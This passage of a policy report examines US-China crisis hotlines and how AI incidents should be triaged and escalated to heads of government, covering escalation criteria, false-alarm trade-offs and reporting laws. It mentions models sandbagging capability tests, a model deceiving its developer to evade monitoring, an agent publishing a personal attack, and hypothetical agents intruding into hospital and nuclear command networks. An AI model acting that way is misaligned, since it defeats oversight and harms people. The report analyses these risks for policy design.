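Washington and Beijing agreed on a cybercrime hotline in 2015 and set it up the following year. Freeman and McFarland review the two countries' crises from 1999 to 2023 and mention no use of it. Police and prosecutors may have used it quietly for ordinary criminal cases, but it has had no visible effect on any dispute between the governments.

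### Why some lines carried messages and others didn't

Routine use is the most common explanation, and it is partly right, because staff who use a line every day know the forms and notice when the equipment fails. But Chinese staff answered routine calls on the Defense Telephone Link too. It matters more whether the routine messages resemble the urgent ones. Accepting holiday greetings does not prepare staff to discuss a collision, but an officer who regularly receives notices of missile launches is practising nearly the same task he would have in an emergency.

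The lines that worked best also required little from the person receiving the message. On 11 September 2001, someone in Moscow had to translate a short text and pass it on, but nobody had to agree to a conversation. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the centres' notifications as "in essence preauthorized". A call on the Defense Telephone Link requires a particular official to come to the phone, and in Beijing the leadership must first decide what he will say. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior Chinese official who dealt directly with a foreign government could be accused of being under foreign influence. The 2015 procedures let either side offer a lower-ranking official, but this doesn't help if that official isn't allowed to speak.

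Freeman and McFarland therefore like a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, for a text-based line with a way to acknowledge receipt without formally replying. A duty officer could confirm that a warning had arrived and leave the political response to others. China has some experience with routine exchanges of this kind. It has an agreement with Russia to notify each other of missile launches, and agreements with Russia and three Central Asian states to exchange data about troops near their borders.

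The record gives less support to Elmgren and Koh's preference for civilian hosts. The 2022 suspensions fit their worry about military contacts, but the silences of 1999 and 2001 involved civilian contacts, a president and a foreign ministry. In 1999 Beijing also cut off a human rights dialogue along with the military exchanges. The naval agreement that survived the invasion of Afghanistan had military hosts on both sides, and the nuclear centres have a civilian host on one side and a military host on the other.

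Godek and Elmgren conclude from the maritime talks and similar precedents that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow, and both governments see some value in taking part. Negotiators can write the first two conditions into an agreement. The maritime agreement had both, but China still suspended the meetings, so the value each side sees in them probably matters most.

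That value seems to depend on what the receiving government fears. In 2020 Beijing feared an attack, and a call from Milley could ease that fear. In 1999 and 2023 the Americans were calling to explain why they had already destroyed something Chinese. Chinese leaders could gain little from listening and might have looked weak. If this is right, China would be more likely to answer a call about the command-network intrusion than one about the hospital breach. A Chinese leader who suspects that a nuclear attack is coming wants to hear from Washington, but may prefer to let Washington wait after an American agent has disabled a hospital, even though Chinese technicians need the server addresses immediately.

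### What the record leaves out

These cases come from a biased sample. Suppose two governments have 20 dangerous misunderstandings in a decade and their line clears up 16 of them within an hour. Few people will hear about those 16, while the other 4 will be in the newspapers. Someone who judged the line by its press coverage would think it had failed every time.

The bias can also favour the lines, because officials who operate them have reason to advertise their successes. The American nuclear centre, for example, keeps a framed copy of its message of 11 September on display. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that message totals don't show that anyone is safer, and that there is little public evidence linking the centres to the absence of an accidental nuclear war. Wars between nuclear powers are too rare for a useful comparison of years with and without a line.

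Moreover, most of the detail about China comes from Americans who placed the calls, and they know how long they waited but can only infer why. American officials tend to tell reporters when Beijing refuses a call, while neither side has much reason to announce that a call quietly settled a tense matter. China's true record of answering calls is therefore probably somewhat better than its public one, but the refusals of 2022 and 2023 are well documented, so it is unlikely to be good.

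### Silence as a message

China would sometimes have left calls unanswered however the line was designed. Freeman and McFarland take their title from a Chinese objection that hotlines are like seatbelts for speeding drivers. Beijing wants American forces to stop operating near China, and hotlines make those operations safer. On this view, answering promptly would reward them. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and leaving a rival guessing adds pressure. In 2023 Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defence, accused Beijing of opening and closing channels to show its pleasure or displeasure.

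China also treats hotlines differently from country to country. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* reports that China has repeatedly avoided using its line with the Philippines but agreed to set one up with Vietnam's navy. The foundation considers this selectivity calculated and advises American planners to treat Chinese willingness to talk as an indicator of risk.

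Calls sometimes go unanswered without any official decision to ignore them. In 1969, during border clashes between China and the Soviet Union, Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin tried to call Mao Zedong. A Chinese telephone operator, acting without orders, told him, "You are a revisionist, therefore I will not connect you." Chinese Premier Zhou Enlai told Nixon the story in 1972.

No procedure can make a government answer if it has decided not to. But a text message delivers its contents even if the receiver refuses to reply, so a Chinese hospital could block a runaway agent while China's leaders were still refusing to speak to Washington. Frequent testing also helps, because if the line worked two hours ago, the caller can be fairly confident that silence is deliberate. The Americans lacked that assurance in April 2001, and for most of a day they could not tell whether Beijing was refusing to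 talk or its offices were closed because it was Sunday.

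## Which incidents should reach a head of government?

Even when a crisis line works, officials have to decide which incidents to bring to the president. Neither the US nor China has published criteria for this. Most published work on AI incidents addresses whether other countries need to act at all, which is a different decision because an incident can require action from a dozen foreign regulators without requiring any head of government to get involved.

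### When other countries need to act

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the full reasoning behind the flowchart that sorts incidents into "escalate", "alert" and "discard". The flowchart's eight criteria come from the EU's AI Act, California's law on advanced models (SB 53), and incident rules in other fields such as health, aviation and banking. An assessor works through the criteria in order and stops at the first one that settles the outcome.

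| Step | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Was an AI system a cause? | If not, discard |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | If not, discard |
| 3 | Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has somebody taken a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)? Has the developer lost the confirmed ability to shut a system down? | If any answer is yes, escalate |
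| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them as one |
| 5 | Has any kind of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Has harm crossed borders, or does containing it require action abroad? | If so, escalate |
| 7 | Will irreversible damage in one country affect others? | If so, escalate |
| 8 | Did people narrowly avoid severe harm that could happen elsewhere? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

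An incident may warrant an "alert" because the affected country lacks the expertise to investigate it or cannot force a foreign developer to fix its product. None of the three outcomes depends on officials' rank, so presidents might never hear about an incident labeled "escalate".

The design favours acting early on limited evidence. At step 1, an assessor who is unsure whether AI was involved keeps the case open while colleagues investigate. Step 3 requires no proof of harm, because a developer who discovers that a model was stolen can't see what the thief does with it. At step 7, the assessor estimates how much of the damage is beyond repair, on a scale from 0 to 1, starting with the worst value the first report supports. The estimate covers four layers: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the model and its data, and repairing harm to society, such as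 lost public trust.

Gomez and colleagues base this caution on an argument about environmental damage that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made in 1974. If an action may be irreversible and better information is coming, keeping one's options open has a value of its own, so an assessor should be slow to downgrade a case. But almost any intrusion could in theory end in disaster, and applying this reasoning loosely would escalate every case. The first report must therefore contain some evidence for the worst case.

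### Ten real incidents

Of ten documented incidents run through the flowchart, five came out as "escalate", and three of those involved states. In the first, according to Anthropic, a Chinese-linked group used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries in September 2025. The second was an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence, and the third was a related effort to fill the internet with propaganda that AI models would absorb in training. All three reached at least level 4 for severity.

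The remaining "escalate" cases harmed many people without a single dramatic event. Users of xAI's Grok generated sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors such as psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. Gomez and colleagues write that neither case reached level 4, and that both were rated "escalate" only because the harm crossed borders. Yet their summary of results gives the ChatGPT case an aggregate score of 4. If the test's designers can grade the same case in two ways, duty officers will too.

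One "alert" case was an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes, then reported it to the company. In the other, an agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The discarded cases were the alleged ricin plot, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in British Columbia.

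Small changes to the facts would have changed several outcomes. Confirmed AI help with making ricin would have triggered step 3 at once. The Moltbook exposure would have moved from "alert" to "escalate" if thieves had used the agents' accounts for financial transactions. An official reading the first report of an incident may not know which version is true.

The framework is inconsistent about military incidents. Its description of step 2 excludes no domain, but the test excluded military incidents and so discarded what would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten. Gomez and colleagues suggest a "refer out" route for such cases. An American-Chinese arrangement would need such a route, because a military exclusion would also discard the command-network intrusion.

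Few of the five "escalate" cases would have required a head of government. Authorities in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations into the Grok images, which was probably the right level of response. The espionage case is harder because outside researchers could not verify Anthropic's main claims, and notifying Beijing would have amounted to accusing it. Whether to make that accusation is a political decision, and the flowchart has no step for cases where the government that should receive the warning is also the suspect.

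### Rules that miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify three kinds of rule that are likely to miss or misclassify incidents when developers have to decide what to report.

- *Waiting for confirmed harm.* Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The developer may never learn whether it did.
- *Judging incidents one at a time.* Each Grok image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while millions of them together would score 4 or 5.
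- *Using terms that nobody can test quickly.* The EU's definition of a serious incident includes infringing obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". A company engineer can't establish that in an afternoon.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend mapping who can observe each stage of an incident and placing triggers where somebody can check them. This would also help in choosing triggers for alerting heads of government. Hostile intent would rarely be confirmed in time to serve as a trigger, but an operator can see when a nuclear command system has logged an intruder.

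A head of government will not be told about every minor breach, even when many have the same source. The flowchart groups incidents that occur within a rolling window of about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for similar deployments, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. These windows would have closed before investigators linked the parts of the Russian campaign, which took months or years. A triage desk that receives reports only from companies would also have missed the campaign, because three of the four linked incidents left no useful trace in any AI developer's systems. Investigators relied on intelligence analysis and journalism to link them.

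### Four questions or seven levels

The International Health Regulations, under which governments tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks, include a decision instrument in Annex 2. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, national officials answer four questions about an event:

- Is it serious?
- Is it unusual?
- Could it spread internationally?
- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

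A country that answers "yes" to two of the questions must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Four diseases always require notification, regardless of the answers: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. Officials don't have to know the cause of an outbreak before they report it.

Eleven of the sixteen possible combinations of answers contain at least two yeses, so the bar for notification is low. That is appropriate because a notification commits nobody to very much, and the WHO's director-general decides separately, sometimes much later, whether to declare an international emergency. A rule for alerting a head of government should be stricter, or should at least distinguish between informing the leader and asking for a decision.

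Annex 2's last question is the most interesting one for AI. It is about how other governments may react, not how dangerous the disease is. An outbreak that kills few people can still do great damage if neighbouring countries close their borders. The same is true of an AI agent that breaks nothing but leads another government to think it is under attack.

The nuclear industry rates the severity of events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident. Governments use the scale to explain events to the public, but it does not determine whom they must notify. Under a convention adopted five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, a government must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of any nuclear accident whose radiological consequences could cross a border. A small release near a border may therefore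 require notification even if a worse accident in the middle of a large country would not.

A severity scale requires an estimate of the damage, which officials often lack in the first hours. They can still answer a yes-or-no question with "probably". AI severity scales are also new. Gomez and colleagues cite a finding from MIT's AI Risk Repository that a language model and human reviewers disagreed on 20% of severity ratings. If two assessors disagreed that often about whether a case was a 3 or a 4, the decision to call the president could depend on which of them rated it.

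Until 2018, humanitarian agencies sorted large disasters into three levels. They now decide only whether to scale up their joint response, based on scale, urgency, complexity, local capacity and the risk of failure. A yes-or-no decision also suits a head of government, who can do little with a severity grade. Grades remain useful to more junior staff, who have to decide which report to read first.

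### Triggers proposed for Washington and Beijing

In comments to VOA, Triolo, Chan and Sisson each suggested a different trigger for the American-Chinese channel. Triolo's was an agent's unauthorised access to internet resources in either country, Chan's was serious physical or economic harm, and Sisson's was an effect on nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

The suggestions can work together because they apply to different ranks. Unauthorised access is a reasonable trigger for one technical office to notify another, since it is easy to observe and requires no proof of damage. It is far too broad a trigger for leaders. Read literally, it would even include an American agent breaking into an American website, which China may not need to hear about. Chan's condition could bring in senior officials or a minister, and Sisson's was meant for presidents.

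*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* would have each government report, within 48 hours, any AI incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. These thresholds are low. By comparison, SB 53 sets the property damage threshold for a "catastrophic" risk at more than $1 billion, 5,000 times as much. Low thresholds are defensible for the voluntary, confidential reports the paper proposes, but an AI failure lasting one afternoon at a single hospital could exceed all three.

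None of these triggers would cover the test finding, because nobody has broken into anything or been hurt. Covering it requires a trigger based on what a model can do, like the one at step 3 of the flowchart.

### The last step up

The flowchart's criteria for involving other countries are a reasonable starting point for the leader's level, but they leave a gap. Suppose a state's own intelligence service runs the agent in the command-network intrusion and can stop it at any time. So far, the agent has only explored the network. Even with military systems in scope, step 3 does not apply, because the operator is in control. Steps 5, 6 and 7 don't apply either, because no harm has occurred. The case ends at step 8 as a near miss, with an "alert". Yet B's president might have only minutes to decide whether the intrusion is the start of a nuclear attack.

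The danger in that case comes from what B might believe, so a rule for which incidents reach leaders needs one criterion for such beliefs and another for whether a leader can contribute anything. With three criteria from the flowchart, the rule has five.

*Severity* matters because a leader can make the whole government drop its other work. It should mean the worst outcome the evidence supports, since waiting for actual harm has the drawbacks described above. Severity alone is a weak reason to involve a leader, because a minister can order a known fix for some very harmful incidents.

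*Spread across borders* brings in more governments, each of which may want an answer from somebody senior. Speed also matters. Gomez and colleagues contrast the SolarWinds intrusion, in which attackers went undetected for about fourteen months, with the NotPetya malware, which struck many organisations almost simultaneously and caused more than $10 billion in damage. A president could have responded to SolarWinds if anybody had noticed it. NotPetya did its damage before anyone could have briefed him, so leaders have to approve the response to incidents like it in advance.

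*Irreversibility* limits how long officials can spend checking a finding. They have time to check if the developer can withdraw a dangerous model as easily next week as today. But if the model's weights are about to be released, officials have to decide before then, because nobody can retrieve every copy once people have downloaded them.

*Risk of being mistaken for an attack* depends on where the agent went, what it did there, and how tense relations are. A malfunction that might seem harmless in an ordinary month could seem hostile during a crisis over Taiwan. Officials who don't know how the other side will interpret an incident should answer "yes".

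One criterion is whether an incident needs a decision that only a leader can take. These decisions concern assurances on behalf of the whole state, retaliation, and disputes that ministers can't settle among themselves. If no such decision is pending, a leader can be informed but has nothing to decide.

These criteria could work much like Annex 2. If at least two of the first four answers were "yes", the leader's security staff would receive a note the same day. A "yes" to the last criterion would send the case to the leader for a decision, whatever the other answers. Any sign of an AI-driven intrusion into nuclear command would bypass the questions, as smallpox does in Annex 2. No government has adopted this rule, and the threshold of two is arbitrary, as in most rules of this kind, but the rule can be tried on the three test cases.

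| Criterion | Test finding | Hospital breach | Command-network intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Yes, though nobody is hurt yet | Yes, if patients are in danger | Yes, though perhaps nothing is damaged yet |
| Spread across borders | Yes, people in B use the model | Yes, from A into B | Yes, if it came from abroad |
| Irreversibility | Only if anyone can download the model | Only if patients die | Yes, if B retaliates |
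| Could look like an attack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Needs a leader's decision | No | Not at first | Yes |
| Result | Note to the leader's staff | Note to the leader's staff, with the leader on call | Leader at once |

The test finding is the clearest example of an incident that needs an international response but not a leader's attention. Under step 3, specialists in both countries should start work that day, while the president's staff only get a note. If the weights are public, the answer on irreversibility changes to "yes", but the result stays the same.

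The hospital breach can become a case for leaders within hours if B's armed forces propose a response, or if B will accept only an assurance from A's president. B's president could be considering retaliation while A's officials still regard the breach as a software fault, so if A learns that B's president is involved, it should treat the last criterion as met.

Cases like the command-network intrusion can bypass the questions because most of the answers depend on facts that nobody has yet. An official who tries to find out where the intruder came from before calling the president may run out of time.

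### False alarms and missed crises

Officials rarely know whether a report is critical, so they have to act on a probability. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that sending a leader a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and failing to report a real crisis does 50. If a report has probability *p* of being critical, withholding it has an expected harm of 50*p*, and sending it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Sending it is better when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/51, about 2%.

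So officials should tell the leader about a case they think is 97% likely to be nothing. Most people would find this uncomfortable, particularly if their superiors remember the false alarms.

Suppose that 500 reports arrive in a year and 5 of them are critical. The staff's rule sends the leader 95% of the critical reports and, by mistake, 2% of the other 495. The leader receives about 15 reports, of which roughly a third are critical. If the rule instead sends 10% of the other 495, the leader receives about 54 reports, of which only 9% are critical.

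| Rule | Reports reaching the leader | Critical reports missed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send nothing up | 0 | 5 | 250 |
| Send everything up | 500 | 0 | 495 |
| Catch 95%, wrongly raise 2% | about 15 | 0.25 | about 22 |
| Catch 95%, wrongly raise 10% | about 54 | 0.25 | 62 |
| Catch 100%, wrongly raise 10% | about 55 | 0 | about 50 |

With these numbers, sending a leader every report is worse than sending none, which is a problem for any leaders-only arrangement that receives many reports. Even a loose rule that never misses a crisis leads to more than twice the total loss of the strict rule, which misses one every four years on average.

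This depends heavily on the figure of 50. The loose rule that catches everything raises about 40 more false alarms a year than the strict rule and prevents about one more missed crisis every four years, so it is better if a missed crisis is more than about 158 times as bad as a false alarm. A misread intrusion into a nuclear command system could easily be that much worse than a wasted hour of a president's time, but a hospital outage probably isn't. The threshold should therefore vary by type of incident and be much looser for nuclear cases.

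A false alarm also does more harm when reports are frequent. A leader who receives fifteen reports a year, about one every three and a half weeks, may read each of them properly. If one arrives every week and nine in ten turn out to be nothing, his attention will drift. If he takes only half of the reports seriously, he effectively misses more than half of the real crises, even though his staff reported nearly all of them.

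The threshold also depends on what the leader does with the report. A false alarm that stays within one government wastes some time, but one that prompts a call to the other president may frighten him or look like an accusation. If the harm from a mistaken call is 10 instead of 1, the same calculation gives a threshold of 10/60, or about 17%. Staff could reasonably wake their own president at 2% and advise him to wait until the probability reaches 17% before calling the other president.

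Nobody knows whether a real triage desk could catch 95% of critical reports while wrongly raising only 2% of the rest. The disagreements over severity ratings suggest that 2% is optimistic. Even at that rate, two out of three reports that reach the leader are false alarms, and if superiors judge officials by those false alarms, the officials will soon become more cautious about passing reports on. It would be fairer and safer to judge them mainly by the critical reports they failed to pass on.

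### Fixed triggers and judgement

A fixed trigger, such as a hospital network being down for six hours, is easy to apply at night, and a junior officer who follows it doesn't have to defend his judgement to a general. But it covers only the incidents people foresaw when they wrote it. Few people drafting triggers in 2024 would have included hundreds of agents cooperating to break into another company. An officer who relies on judgement can respond to unforeseen incidents, but he takes longer to decide and superiors can put pressure on him.

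The most sensible way to combine fixed triggers with judgement is to let the officer add cases but not remove them. If a trigger goes off, he sends the case up even if he thinks it trivial, and he can say so in the brief. If no trigger goes off but something looks wrong, he can send it up too. This produces more false alarms than either method alone, which is a reason to keep the list of fixed triggers short. The list will also go out of date. Gomez and colleagues point to the annual review of prohibited practices under the EU's AI Act as a model for revising the conditions at step 3.

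The framework also keeps the criteria separate from the threshold values, so that countries with different tolerance for risk can use the same criteria. That might suit Washington and Beijing, which could agree on criteria long before they agreed on thresholds. Different thresholds would do little harm in technical notifications, but they would be awkward between heads of government, since one president might call about an incident that had not met the threshold for briefing the other.

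### Near misses

A near miss is an event that almost caused severe harm. Under the flowchart, it leads to an "alert" if other developers or countries could have the same weakness, and otherwise goes no further. In the Moltbook case, which is typical, the company fixed the database within hours, and the useful information was that other agent platforms might have the same fault. Specialists can act on that information without involving a head of government.

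There should be an exception for incidents in which luck prevented the harm. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between an incident that a working safeguard stopped and one that ended well by chance, but haven't settled how to classify them. If a safeguard kept an agent out of a nuclear command network, the system worked, but if the agent got in and happened to do nothing, the leader should hear about it as though it had done damage, because next time it might.

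Leaders should also hear about trends. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is one crisis for every 20 near misses. If near misses rise from 4 a year to 40, the expected number of crises rises from one every five years to two a year, even though no single near miss warranted a leader's attention. Trends also matter for continuous harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots. These would always meet the flowchart's test for cross-border spread, so Gomez and colleagues recommend setting a baseline and escalating when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud.

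All of this requires people to report events that did no visible damage and might embarrass them. Civil aviation gets such reports partly because, under its international rules, investigations are meant to prevent accidents and not to assign blame. Two governments that suspect each other of espionage will find it harder to promise not to assign blame.

### Gaming the thresholds

Some people will try to stay below a threshold once they know it. A company could value its losses just below the threshold, or report one intrusion as four small ones. EU rules for banks and other financial firms address splitting by adding up incidents that have the same apparent cause over six months. Reviewers can check for understated figures by looking for clusters just below the threshold. If the threshold is six hours, and 30 hospital outages in a year last between five and six hours but only 3 last between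 six and seven, somebody may be understating their length. Technicians may also be restoring the network faster to stay under the limit, which would be a benefit of the threshold.

AI systems may also evade thresholds. Gomez and colleagues cite research in which models deliberately did worse on tests of their abilities, known as sandbagging. A trigger that depends on a model reaching a certain test score could therefore fail if the model holds back, so evaluators also need to watch how it behaves in ordinary use.

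Governments could publish the thresholds companies use to report incidents and keep the thresholds for involving a leader confidential. This would make it harder for a criminal group or a third country to stay just below the leader's threshold or trigger it on purpose. It would not stop the other party to the agreement from doing so, because that party negotiated the thresholds and knows, for example, how long a hospital can be offline before the president is told. The only safeguard against a rival that plans around the thresholds is to let officials escalate cases that meet none of them.

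## What must each government have at home before a channel can work?

Officials can apply a threshold to an incident or warn another government about it only if they know it has happened. Most incidents involving frontier models (the most capable of their time) begin inside private companies.

In the United States, a warning would typically start with the developer, which reports to an emergency office in California. That office may forward the report to Washington, where someone has to recognize its importance and take it to national-security officials, who can brief the president. Only the developer's report is legally required. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers report 80% of serious incidents, California forwards 70% of those reports, federal staff recognize the importance of 80% of what they receive, and 70% of those cases reach someone with permission to speak to Beijing.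 The channel then carries about 31% of serious incidents, however good the connection is. If California forwarded every report automatically, the figure would be about 45%.

China's path is shorter because its main regulator, the CAC, is close to the top leadership. But the best-documented duty at the start of that path concerns illegal content rather than accidents.

### What companies must report, and by when

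California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law also protects employee whistleblowers (CalMatters, 2025).

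The legal text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, materialises and does harm;
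- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last covers an event that has harmed nobody. The 24-hour deadline doesn't change this, because it applies only to events that already meet the definition. Read literally, the law would not require a developer to report the hospital breach until a patient was harmed, unless the agent had also deceived the developer or the damage was enormous. The command-network intrusion could go unreported for the same reason.

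The test finding falls outside the definition. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A dangerous result might appear there, but far too late to serve as a warning. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal by Joe O'Brien published by IAPS for this kind of case, describes a process for deciding whom to tell first when someone discovers that a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

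New York's RAISE Act sets a stricter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table compares the two laws. Its 72-hour deadline comes from the New York State Senate's text, and most of the rest comes from *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

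| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that one has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief in one |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
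| Sharing with the federal government | Optional | Optional |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

New York's rule on when the reporting period begins may matter as much as its shorter deadline, since a company can't gain time by prolonging its investigation. But both states let their own officials decide whether to share anything with the federal government. California's officials must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Outsiders also have difficulty telling which companies must report. In late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to meet California's computing threshold, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

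The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires providers to report them to national regulators, and lets providers file an incomplete report first and add details later. In November 2025, Wei and Heim described this duty as not yet implemented. Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. An American developer may therefore have to report an incident to both California and the European Commission, even though no AI law requires it to tell the US federal government.

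China has regulated generative AI since August 2023. Companies must report "illegal content" to the government and give users a way to report problems. Because some Chinese evaluators class help with hazardous chemicals as illegal content, the reporting requirement might cover the test finding, which SB 53 would miss. It is much less suited to an agent that breaks into a hospital. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) mentions Chinese frameworks that require rapid reporting of serious incidents, but does not cite a specific rule or give a deadline in hours.

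Beijing has done more on planning. Its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, as Karson and Koh point out. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee and CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency team, issued version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and includes a system for grading risks. Seventeen Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, according to China Daily. But officials can act on the emergency plan only if someone tells them about an incident.

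### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim's study, presented at the AAAI artificial-intelligence conference in 2026, examines how the United States collects reports in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each reporting system by seven design choices. The choices for SB 53 are roughly as follows.

| Dimension | Options | SB 53 |
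| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Some of both |
| Who submits and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments and others | Developers and the public report to a state office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
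| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Optional sharing and a yearly anonymised summary |

Wei and Heim find that reporting systems seldom pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. A company that expects a fine will say as little as the law allows. Wei and Heim suggest that a government may need several systems, each with one goal.

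Mandatory reporting rules usually cover severe harm, and they produce reports. Medical device manufacturers, who must report, submit an estimated 90% of the reports in a central US Food and Drug Administration database. Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring careless practices.

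However, companies can avoid reporting incidents if a threshold is poorly worded. Kesari also looked at states that exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies there did not disclose breaches even when the thieves had taken the encryption key too, and complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. SB 53's requirement of death or injury could similarly leave thefts of model weights unreported. Some car makers have exploited vague rules by denying during federal investigations that a fault concerned safety, and one later recalled its cars for the same fault.

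A threshold can also be too low, so that the office gets more reports than it can handle. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for the most serious AI incidents, with a short report soon after discovery and details later. This partly addresses a warning in the NIST workshop slides against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. A foreign government needs the first report because it has to protect itself before the analysis is finished.

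In some industries, most of the evidence about safety comes from near misses. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% did major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI is at all similar, a reporting law that covers only injuries will miss most of the information that could prevent them. Reporting of near misses tends to be voluntary, and Wei and Heim find general agreement that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

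Voluntary reporting has worked very well in American aviation and badly on the railways. Aviation's confidential system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. Rail officials copied the system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. AI companies may behave more like the railways because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data. The AI industry also has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

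The United States added its cybersecurity reporting requirements one at a time. Twenty-two federal agencies have created at least 45 of them, and some are duplicates. If AI reporting grows the same way, a Chinese official who asks what Washington knows about an incident might get several partial answers.

The study has limits as a guide to a US-China arrangement. All nine cases are American, and Wei and Heim don't weigh costs against benefits or cover most security incidents, such as the theft of a model. Still, they make a good case for two reporting systems, a mandatory one for severe incidents and a protected voluntary one for near misses. CAISI could plausibly run the voluntary one, because it can't fine anyone.

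### Expertise without authority

The federal government's main attempt to learn more about frontier models is an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under a voluntary framework, developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. National-security agencies, working with CAISI, use a classified benchmark to assess the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The order rejects mandatory licensing, as GCSP stresses. It helps the government learn before release what a model can do, but its central process does not require a company to report what the model does afterwards.

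The order puts CAISI in an awkward position because security agencies lead the classified assessment, even though CAISI's staff know the most about testing frontier models. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, now leads the centre, according to Asia Society.

The expertise-authority gap that Asia Society describes runs both ways, since experts may lack the power to decide and officials who have it often can't evaluate a model. Asia Society finds no American agency that combines technical evaluation, national-security review, attention to industrial policy, diplomacy and political authorisation. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House body that helped to draft the June order, has sought the leading role, but it usually works on defending networks. The National Security Agency has far more influence and technical skill, but it also conducts offensive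 cyber operations, so Beijing would probably not welcome it as a partner in an incident dialogue.

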